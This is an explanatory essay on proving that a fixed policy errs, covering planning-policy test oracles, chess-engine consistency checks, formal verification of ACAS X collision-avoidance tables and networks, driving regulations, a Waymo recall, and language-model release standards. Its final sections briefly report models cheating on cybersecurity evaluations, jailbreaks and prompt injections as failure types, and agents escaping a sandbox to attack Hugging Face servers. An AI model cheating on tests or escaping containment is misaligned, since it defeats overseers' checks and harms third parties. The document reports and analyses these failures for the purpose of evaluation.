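Suppose a truck at a depot has 5 units of fuel and must take a parcel from a warehouse to a customer. It needs 2 units to drive from the depot to the warehouse, 2 from the warehouse to the customer, and 3 from the depot to the customer. A replay shows that the policy drives to the customer first, then to the warehouse, and loads the parcel with no fuel left to deliver it. The plan "drive to the warehouse, load, drive to the customer, unload" needs only 4 units, so the failure was avoidable and the starting state is a bug. With 3 units of fuel, the policy also fails, but that starting state is not a bug because any successful plan must visit the warehouse and then the customer, which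 takes at least 4 units.

The four-step plan is a short witness, which anyone can check by adding 2 and 2. So if the claim "this policy never fails where a plan of moderate length exists" is false, it still has a short refutation made up of a starting state, a replay and a plan. Showing that a failure was unavoidable is generally harder because it requires ruling out every plan.

A bug is a state, and the policy may not make the decision that causes the failure until much later. In the truck example, the mistake is the first drive, which leaves 2 units of fuel when the job now takes 4. Proving this requires a plan that works from the state before the drive and an argument that no plan works from the state after it. Sometimes no single decision causes the failure. Steinmetz and colleagues describe two states, each with one action that reaches the goal and another that leads to the other state.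 A policy that always switches never reaches the goal, although the goal is still reachable after every switch. Chinook could have failed in the same way by moving forever between winning checkers positions.

### Finding bugs without solving the problem

Deciding whether a state is a bug is at least as hard as planning, and people train policies mainly where planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use *test oracles*, programs that confirm some bugs but miss others.

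Planners can often compute quickly that no plan costs less than, say, 10. If the policy's plan costs 14, this lower bound doesn't show that a cheaper plan exists, because the cheapest might also cost 14. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that such bounds add nothing even when the tester compares the state with another one. A tester with no other information has to find a better plan.

One oracle, Aras, takes the policy's plan and tries to shorten it. Another tries other actions for up to two steps, then lets the policy continue from the resulting state. In some domains the agent can repair the effects of any action, so every test state has a plan that reaches the goal, and every failure to reach it is a bug.

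The test states came from random walks. The program repeatedly picked a state it had already collected, took up to five actions from there and kept the state it reached, until it had 200 states or five hours had passed. It favoured actions after which the policy needed many steps to reach the goal, and it kept a state only if that state combined facts in a way no earlier one had. The policies were neural networks called ASNets, each trained for one of ten standard planning domains. The table gives averages per problem for five of them:

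| Domain | Test states | States where the policy fails | Share of these failures that are bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 100% |
| Transport | 151 | 100 | 100% |
| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 4.6% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 139 | 131 | 1.1% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% |

The last three domains contain dead ends, and for each one Steinmetz and colleagues wrote a special program that decides whether a state has a plan. In Spanner, a tester who counted every failure as a bug would have reported about 140 bugs per problem, all of them false. In Gripper, the policy reached the goal from every test state, but Aras found a better plan for 90% of those states.

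### Comparing a failure with a harder case

A tester who knows that one situation is easier than another can sometimes avoid the search. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tried this on three simple games in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. In one, Highway, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without hitting other traffic. Suppose the policy crashes. The tester adds another car to the road ahead and runs the policy again. If the policy now gets through, the original crash was avoidable, because the same driving would have worked without the extra car.

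The traffic is partly random, so Eniser and colleagues fixed the seed for both runs. This test uses hindsight, so a decision that leads to a crash under one seed may still be the best choice for a driver who can't foresee the traffic. They therefore also looked for states where the policy's *probability* of failing was higher than it had to be, estimating each probability from 50 runs. Highway is small enough for an exact calculation, and the method found an average of 553 of the 589 such bugs there over eight trials. With fixed seeds it found 71 of 80. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable.

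The result is only as reliable as the judgment that one situation is easier than the other. Removing a car clearly makes driving easier. It is plausible, but less certain, that smoother ground makes walking easier for the robot in the third game.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that works out such relations for planning problems, including how much harder one state can be to solve than another. If state t can be solved in at most 2 more steps than state s, and the policy takes 10 steps from s and 13 from t, then t can be solved in at most 12 steps, so the policy has a bug at t. These oracles found bugs much faster than the ones that search for better plans.

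### When something can interfere with the plan

A fixed list of actions is no longer enough when an opponent or an uncertain outcome can upset the plan. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a state as safe if some policy avoids disaster whatever the outcomes of its actions. A *fault* is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Proving a fault requires a policy that avoids disaster from the state before the decision, whatever the outcomes, and a proof that no such policy exists after at least one possible outcome of the decision.

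In the counter game, proving that taking 1 counter from ten was a mistake also requires two trees of moves, one to show that taking 2 would have won and one to show that the opponent wins from nine.

Jain and colleagues could often decide the question by search. Their best program classified almost all test states within a fraction of a second and found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, usually exactly one. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in disaster must contain a fault, so in the other failing runs either the start was already unsafe or the program failed to classify some state. They required a policy only to avoid disaster, not to reach the goal as well. This makes a safe alternative easy to find, because a policy can often avoid disaster by going around in circles, but a chess player can't win that way.

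### Evaluations that cannot both be right

In most chess positions, nobody can write out either of the two trees. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead look for contradictions in a model's answers. Their method needs a rule that the correct answers to several questions must satisfy, even though nobody knows those answers. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

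They applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins). Two positions that the rules of chess make equivalent should get the same rating:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
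| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two sides' pieces | 400,000 | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Fluri and colleagues ran the engine deterministically, so chance did not cause the failures. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also used a genetic algorithm to breed positions that would make the engine contradict itself. The engine's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of these positions, compared with 0.05% of random positions at the same level of search.

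Small differences between an engine's ratings mean little, because a chess game with perfect play is a win, a draw or a loss, so a rating of 0.3 already expresses uncertainty. A large difference shows a serious error, but usually not which rating is wrong. This was clearer in one position from a master-level game, where the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. The move had allowed White to checkmate.

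The method also works where nobody can look up the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail. In 78 cases the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong, whatever the right policy on bail is.

Hu, Cao and colleagues ran similar tests in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) on six language models from late 2025, five of which answered without reasoning first. The models rated positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and two ratings counted as consistent if they differed by at most 300, about the value of a knight. When Hu and colleagues rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, and in 818 answers they gave as the reason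 a second king that wasn't there. Under three milder changes (mirroring the board, swapping colours, and describing the position in words), between 13% and 41% of the pairs with two ordinary ratings were inconsistent.

In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the two positions were not strictly equivalent, because the original allowed castling at some point and the rotated one did not. Hu and colleagues kept such pairs only if the engine Stockfish rated both positions within 80 centipawns of each other, so for these pairs the contradiction depends on Stockfish as well as on the rules of chess.

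### Consistent and wrong

An evaluator that rates every chess position 0 passes all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks and is useless. Real models can also be more consistent than accurate, though less extremely. Kimi K2 Turbo's ratings of a position and its mirror image differed by only 95 centipawns on average, the best result of the six models, but its ratings of the original positions were on average 396 centipawns away from Stockfish's. Hu and colleagues also report that other researchers eliminated Stockfish's own inconsistencies by letting it search deeper, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the deeper ratings correct.

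Passing one check may not help a model pass the others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Strong contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but contradictions between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Letting a policy play both sides can also prove that it makes a mistake somewhere, without showing which move was the mistake. Suppose the counter program that removes 1 unless it can take everything plays both sides from eight. The game runs 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 0, and the first player loses. If the first player instead opens by taking 2 and the program plays all the later moves, the game runs 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 0, and the first player wins. If the program played the best move in every position, no change of opening could improve the first player's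 result, so it must make a mistake somewhere. The opening was not the mistake, because the first player loses from eight against best play, whatever they take. In the second game, the mistake comes at six, where the program takes 1 for the second player instead of 2.

Every imperfect deterministic program has a pair of games like this, as long as all games end. One such pair starts from a position where the program errs but would make no errors afterwards, so a better move there must lead to a better result. A false claim that a program plays the best move in *every* position, for both sides, therefore has a short refutation if the games are of moderate length.

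### When the test for failure is itself a position claim

"This policy always plays the best move" usually means something narrower, namely that the policy makes no mistake in the games it actually plays, on its own side, from a given start. This is still a claim about one fixed policy, and it looks much like the claim that the policy never loses:

Never loses: ∀y₁ … ∀yₖ : π does not lose to y₁, …, yₖ

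Never errs: ∀y₁ … ∀yₖ : π never moves from a won position to a lost one

The second line is for games without draws. Anyone can check the part after the colon in the first line by looking at the end of the game. In the second line, that part contains the words "won" and "lost", each of which stands for an alternating series of "there is a move" and "for every reply". A program that never loses at Othello may still fail the second test, because it can miss a win after an opponent's blunder.

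A small construction shows that the alternation can't be avoided in general. Before any position P in a game of moderate length, we can add a choice between conceding and playing on from P. A policy that always concedes then has only one game, which lasts one move and is trivial to replay. But conceding was a mistake exactly if the player can win from P, so judging this move is as hard as judging P. Deciding whether a policy ever errs in its own games is therefore PSPACE-complete, like deciding who wins. The problem is no harder than that, because a computer can go through the opponent's moves one sequence at a time and judge each position. Self-play doesn't help, because the policy never reaches P in its own games. The policy might play nonsense from P, but a contradiction among those moves wouldn't show that conceding was a mistake.

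In practice, testers rely on long engine searches instead of proving that a position is winning. *CheatBench* does this for its thirty hard chess puzzles and its Go positions. Such searches are enough for measuring how often agents cheat, but an agent that fails to win has made a mistake only if the position was in fact winning, which a search doesn't prove.

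## Aircraft and cars: which collisions could have been avoided

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the current system, TCAS, after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, and has been working on a successor called ACAS X. A recorded near-collision would refute the claim that ACAS X always keeps aircraft apart. To show that its advice was at fault, an investigator must also show that different advice would have kept them apart. A tester must do the same kind of thing to establish a bug in a planning policy.

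### A table of advice

ACAS X issues instructions called *advisories*, each of which limits the aircraft's vertical speed. A few examples:

| Advisory | What the pilot may do |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | anything |
| Do not climb | fly level or descend |
| Do not descend | fly level or climb |
| Climb at 1,500 | climb at 1,500 feet per minute or faster |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | climb at 2,500 feet per minute or faster |

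The system's core is a lookup table with about 648 billion entries. Each entry describes a situation by the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the horizontal distance, the relative speed and direction, and the previous advisory. It holds a score for every advisory, which the designers computed from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. In that model, a *near mid-air collision*, where the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, counts as a large loss, and any advisory counts as a small one because pilots dislike needless alerts. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between entries and picks the advisory with the best score, subject to some further rules.

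The table is therefore a fixed policy. Its choices are optimal for the designers' model and penalties, but a good score doesn't prove that an advisory will keep the aircraft apart.

### Safe and safeable advisories

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out from the laws of motion when an advisory does keep them apart. In their model the other aircraft, the *intruder*, holds a constant vertical speed, and both aircraft fly straight when seen from above. The uncertainty comes from the pilot who receives the advisory, who may react late or climb faster than necessary. An advisory A is *safe* if no permitted way of following it ever leads to a near collision:

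∀p ∀t : if the pilot follows A in manner p, there is no near collision at time t

There are infinitely many manners p, but a single flight path can stand for all of them. Suppose the advisory is to climb and the intruder is below. The most dangerous pilot is then the one who complies as weakly as the advisory allows. If this pilot reacts at once, the aircraft's height above its starting point after t seconds is

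½at² + vt until it reaches the required vertical speed u, and

ut − (u − v)²/2a after that,

where v is its vertical speed at the start and a is the smallest permitted acceleration. Every other permitted path lies above this one. The advisory is safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. Jeannin and colleagues turned the condition into inequalities without quantifiers and proved the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A computer can then test an advisory with a little arithmetic.

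The engineers behind ACAS X found this condition too strict. Their system often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, so the first advisory needn't prevent a collision by itself. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make the situation safe. With one later advisory B, which the pilot follows in manner q, this means

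∀p ∃B ∀q ∀t : there is no near collision at time t

This has the same alternation as a position claim, with the pilot's behavior in place of the opponent's moves. ACAS X can base its choice of B on how the pilot follows A.

The condition that Jeannin and colleagues actually checked has a different order:

∃B ∀p ∀q ∀t : there is no near collision at time t

The stricter condition fixes B when the system issues A, and B must be the strongest advisory in either the same direction as A or the opposite one. Moving a "there is" forward in this way made the four-variable logical formula false, and it can make this condition fail too. ACAS X might do best to order a descent if the aircraft turns out to be low when B is due, and a climb if it turns out to be high. The condition would then reject an advisory that the system could still have corrected. Within the model, though, it never accepts an advisory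 that leaves the aircraft in danger.

### Comparing the conditions with the table

Jeannin and colleagues call a table entry a *counterexample* only if its advisory fails the condition and some other advisory passes. If every advisory fails, they call the situation *unresolvable*. They had already compared a small part of an earlier version of the table in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The later comparison ran for about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. It repeated the check under 16 combinations of assumptions about pilots' delays and accelerations, which is why the table gives ranges:

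| Condition | Situations | Counterexamples | Unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, head-on encounters only (2015) | 4.46 million | 32,782 | 11,524 |
| Safe, with no earlier advisory in force | about 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safeable | 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The number of counterexamples fell so much between the last two rows because many of the first advisories were mild and could still be corrected.

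One counterexample to the "safe" condition is simple enough to check by hand. The intruder starts 4,000 feet ahead of the aircraft with ACAS X and 600 feet above it. The horizontal distance between them shrinks by 200 feet per second, so it reaches zero after 20 seconds. The intruder is descending at 25 feet per second, and the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33. If neither changes course, they reach the same height after about 10 seconds, when they are still 1,900 feet apart. At 20 seconds, the climbing aircraft is 660 feet above its starting height and the intruder is 100 feet above that same height, so they pass 560 feet apart.

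The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off immediately, with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft gains another 68 feet and stays at that height. At 20 seconds the intruder is only 32 feet higher, which is a near collision. These two calculations prove that the advisory fails if no other advisory follows it and that continuing to climb would have worked. ACAS X could still have prevented the near collision by issuing a stronger advisory in time. The ACAS X team had found the same behavior in simulations and was already correcting it.

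In a counterexample to the "safeable" condition, two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart, closing slowly and both descending. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and a new advisory takes effect after seven, neither the strongest descent advisory nor a reversal can guarantee separation. The advised aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest descent advisory is for only 2,500. A series of climb advisories from the start would have kept the aircraft apart.

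A counterexample of either kind proves that a safe alternative existed in the model. It is weaker evidence that the table's own advisory leads to a collision, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. For the same reason, "unresolvable" doesn't mean a collision was unavoidable. Jeannin and colleagues tested the full system on many of the counterexamples to the "safe" condition, and it resolved many of those with later advisories.

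They checked only the table's entries, not the interpolated values between them, and assumed that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. They also assumed that the intruder holds a constant course, which is another large simplification. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

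### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also order turns. Its horizontal advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The table for them takes more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, which together take less than 3 megabytes, to replace it. Each network covers one previous advisory and one range of times until the aircraft reach the same height. It receives the distance, two angles and two speeds, and returns a score for each advisory.

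Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks. Each has the form

∀x in a given region : the network's output for x meets a given requirement

where x is a list of five numbers. This is a policy claim about a single decision, so a counterexample doesn't even need a sequence of moves. It is one input, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Finding one is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved by building networks that encode logical formulas. Confirming that none exists is therefore coNP-complete, like checking a set of Skolem functions.

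The difficulty comes from the networks' 300 internal units, called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, the network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program temporarily lets a unit's input and output break the ReLU rule, repairs the violations, and splits a unit into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often had only one possible state.

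| Property | Networks | Result | Time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, unsettled for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | holds for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
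| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unsettled | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails | 11 hours |

The three remaining properties, each about one network, all held. One of them took 50 hours.

The 35 failures in the second row came from the networks' strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, which the researchers decided was acceptable even for a distant intruder. The counterexamples still refute the property as written, but they led the researchers to reject the requirement instead of the networks. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy with the lookup table. It had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

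The ten properties don't include collision avoidance, because that depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), later work proved that open-source networks of this type, HCAS and VCAS, avoid collisions when combined with a model of the aircraft.

Replacing the tables with networks also created a new policy. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it orders a turn. This refutes the claim that the networks reproduce the tables, but not the claim that they are safe, because a different turn may also avoid the intruder. Katz and colleagues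 mention that the networks sometimes did better than the table because the networks' output varies smoothly.

Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the tables without changing any advisory. They store each table as a decision diagram, which tests the input one bit at a time and merges identical parts. One table of nearly 90 million situations shrank to a diagram with 483,638 nodes. Verifying a property then means checking whether the set of situations that violate it is empty. *Safety nets*, a compromise, keep the networks but divide the possible inputs into boxes. In each box, a verification tool checks whether the network agrees with the table, and the system uses the table's advice where the network is unreliable.

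### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Developers of such tools have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Reluplex had sometimes needed days for one question.

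The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main track, finding 1,182 counterexamples and proving 1,982 properties. Larger networks are still hard to verify. When a researcher gave the same tool 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, 2,994 remained unanswered.

The organizers check every counterexample by running the network on it. But computers round numbers, so two programs can disagree about an output that lies almost exactly on the boundary. Since 2026, a counterexample has counted as proof that another tool is wrong only if it meets the original conditions exactly, as computed in one fixed software environment.

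The organizers have no comparable check for the answer "no counterexample exists". If tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it. If every tool misses a counterexample, nobody notices, except on a few problems built to have known answers. One experimental tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code. A counterexample is just as convincing no matter who wrote the program that found it, but a bare statement that none exists is only as trustworthy as the program. For Ladner and colleagues, a longer-term goal is proofs that another program can check, like the certificates for logical formulas.

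### The careful driver

Road traffic has no complete table of correct decisions, so regulators compare automated cars with people. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs the approval of vehicles with automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the person behind the wheel does something else. The original rules allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h for systems that can also change lanes when they bring the car to safety. An authority approves a type of system with identified software, so the approval concerns a particular policy.

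The system must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide which ones are preventable, an annex describes two models of a "competent and careful" driver. Using such a model as the test gives a claim of the form

∀s : if the careful driver avoids a collision in scenario s, the system avoids one too

It is harder to determine whether *any* driving could have prevented a collision, because that means considering every possible combination of braking and steering. The regulation requires a comparison with only one alternative driver, whose behavior the model already specifies. A refutation therefore needs only two runs of the same scenario, in which the system crashes and the model driver doesn't.

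Consider a *cut-in*, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. The automated car is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), and the other car enters at 20 and keeps that speed. Suppose the careful driver starts braking after 1 second and then slows by 6 meters per second every second. (These are round figures for the example, not the regulation's.) The gap shrinks by 10 meters before the braking starts and by another

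10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 meters

before the speeds match. The careful driver therefore avoids the collision if the gap was more than 18.3 meters at the start.

If the gap was 20 meters and the automated car braked equally hard but only after 1.5 seconds, it needed 23.3 meters to avoid a collision. It therefore hit the other car at a relative speed of about 6.3 meters per second, or 23 km/h. The recording proves that the cars collided, and the calculation shows that a careful driver would have avoided the collision.

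With a gap of 15 meters, the careful driver crashes as well, so the same collision wouldn't count against the system. But a system that brakes after half a second needs only 13.3 meters and would have stopped closing the gap in time. So a collision can be unpreventable by the regulation's standard and still be avoidable. Swerving might also have worked, or slowing down earlier when the other car began to drift toward the lane. The result depends on which driver model the assessor uses and when the scenario begins. The assessor also has to assume that the other car would have driven the same way whatever happened behind it.

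### A recall over stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing them anyway. School officials counted at least 19 cases after the school year began in August 2025, Good Morning America reported. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October after another incident in Georgia. Waymo announced a software recall on 5 December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

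NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the behavior to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. This change caused the software to sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued while the stop arm was still out. A change to one part of the policy had created a fault elsewhere, as with the KataGo patch that made the program ruin its own positions.

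Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and listed all of them as having the defect because they had all run the affected software. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

One recorded violation refutes the claim "this software never drives on while a school bus's stop arm is out", and the refutation applies to every car with the same software. Nobody has to prove that a collision was avoidable, because the rule forbids the behavior itself and the car clearly should have stayed where it was. If a car had hit a child, blame for the injury would also have required an argument that a car obeying the rule, or a careful driver, would have avoided the child.

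It also matters which software a car was running. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when only some cars had received the correction. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined because it believed its recent updates were sufficient. The earlier recordings don't refute that belief, though one from an updated car could. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Comparing the cars with human drivers means comparing rates, so no single recording can settle it.

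### The new UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations of their kind. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) notes that there are two, which documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs identify as UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026 as the date of entry into force.

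Manufacturers must show that their systems don't pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence, and they must also manage safety throughout the company. A recording can refute a premise of the safety case, such as "the car always stops for a school bus", but a single crash doesn't refute the claim that the risk is reasonable. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. Waymo found the first known case of its school-bus fault through this kind of monitoring.

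## Releasing a model version

When a company releases a language model, it approves a program before knowing what people will ask the program to do. This is the approval of a policy, like the UN approval of a car with identified software. The company's claim depends on which software the approval covers, what counts as a failure and how much failure is acceptable.

### What a model's name leaves open

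A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses them to compute a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The *sampling settings* control how the system picks one token from these probabilities. The system repeats this process until the answer is complete. In a released product, the developer also writes standing instructions that precede every conversation, connects tools such as web search, and adds safeguards such as *classifiers*, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. Changing any of these parts produces a different policy, even if the weights stay the same.

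For example, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several configurations of OpenAI's flagship model before its release on 17 November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). All had the same underlying weights. With full safeguards, the model refused a certain set of dangerous requests throughout the assessment. An early configuration without the separate classifiers rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. A transcript from the early configuration refutes a claim about that configuration, but not one about the product OpenAI released.

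How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. An approval based on the lower figure covers a model only when it is used with those instructions.

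Safeguards can be a condition of release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and stated that the model needed stronger safeguards. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection including sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. If monitoring relies on people, it is hard to count as part of a fixed policy, because they may respond differently the next time.

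### How much failure is acceptable

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, covers many kinds of failure, including false statements, disobeyed restrictions and deception. It also covers *jailbreaks*, where a user gets the model to provide forbidden help, and *prompt injections*, where material the model reads, such as an email, makes it act against the wishes of the people it works for. A program can check whether a model revealed a secret number, but deciding whether an answer deceived somebody takes judgment, so people who read the same transcript may disagree.

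Once it is clear what counts as a failure, an approval can set one of three standards. In the table, π is the approved configuration, and an input is everything that users and tools supply.

| Bar | What the approval claims | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | π does not fail on any input | one genuine transcript of a failure |
| At most this rate | in a stated kind of use, π fails in at most a given share of runs | a representative sample with more failures than luck explains |
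| Not without this much effort | no attacker with less than a given budget has more than a small chance of making π fail | an attack that works often enough within the budget, with a record of its full cost |

Suppose the release standard is a failure rate of at most 1%, and a tester makes 300 independent runs. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would complete all 300 without a failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If no run fails, the tester can therefore claim with about 95% confidence that the model meets the standard. Seven failures would count against that claim, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail at least seven times in only about 3% of such tests. A single failure would refute the claim that the model never fails, but would leave open whether its failure rate is at most 1%.

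A failure rate also applies only to a particular mix of inputs. A model that fails on one ordinary request in a million can fail every time for an attacker who has found the right request. Some approvals therefore need to set a minimum for the effort an attack takes, counting the work of finding it as well as carrying it out. That effort can drop overnight, because once somebody publishes a working attack, others can find it with almost no work.

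Developers don't always state a number. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities only once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group advises on whether the safeguards meet this standard, and the company's leaders decide. A transcript can refute the claim that the risks are sufficiently minimized only if people agree on what "sufficiently" means.

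### Can tests ever establish safety?

The claim that a model never cheats is already false of many current models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, argue that even if a model passed every test, this would not assure anyone that it was safe.

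Their example is a sandbox. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left the environment that was supposed to isolate them, and about 700 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Kang and Kim write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the safety requirement". Anyone can check this for a given x and s by running the program. The claim that P is safe is then

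∀x ∀s : not Viol(P, x, s)

Logicians call a claim of this form Π₁ and its denial, "there are an x and an s such that Viol(P, x, s)", Σ₁. They correspond to coNP and NP, but with no limit on the length of the witness or the time needed to check it. An exploit is a witness that proves the Σ₁ claim, but passed tests don't prove the Π₁ claim, because no list of them covers every x and s.

Kang and Kim then use Turing's theorem that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. From an unsafe program Q and any program M, they construct a new program that first runs M harmlessly and, if M stops, behaves like Q. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops. A procedure that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also decide which programs stop, which is impossible.

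A tester may try a limited number of inputs on each program and report "no violation found" if none of them causes a violation. Kang and Kim prove that any such tester gives this report for infinitely many unsafe programs, even if a clever AI chooses the inputs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list those programs in a table and correct the answers. The corrected tester would then decide safety for every program, which is impossible.

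The theorem is correct, but it concerns programs in general. For any single program, either a trivial procedure that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which. The tester can be wrong about infinitely many programs without often being wrong about programs that people write, since the ones it misses may be rare or contrived.

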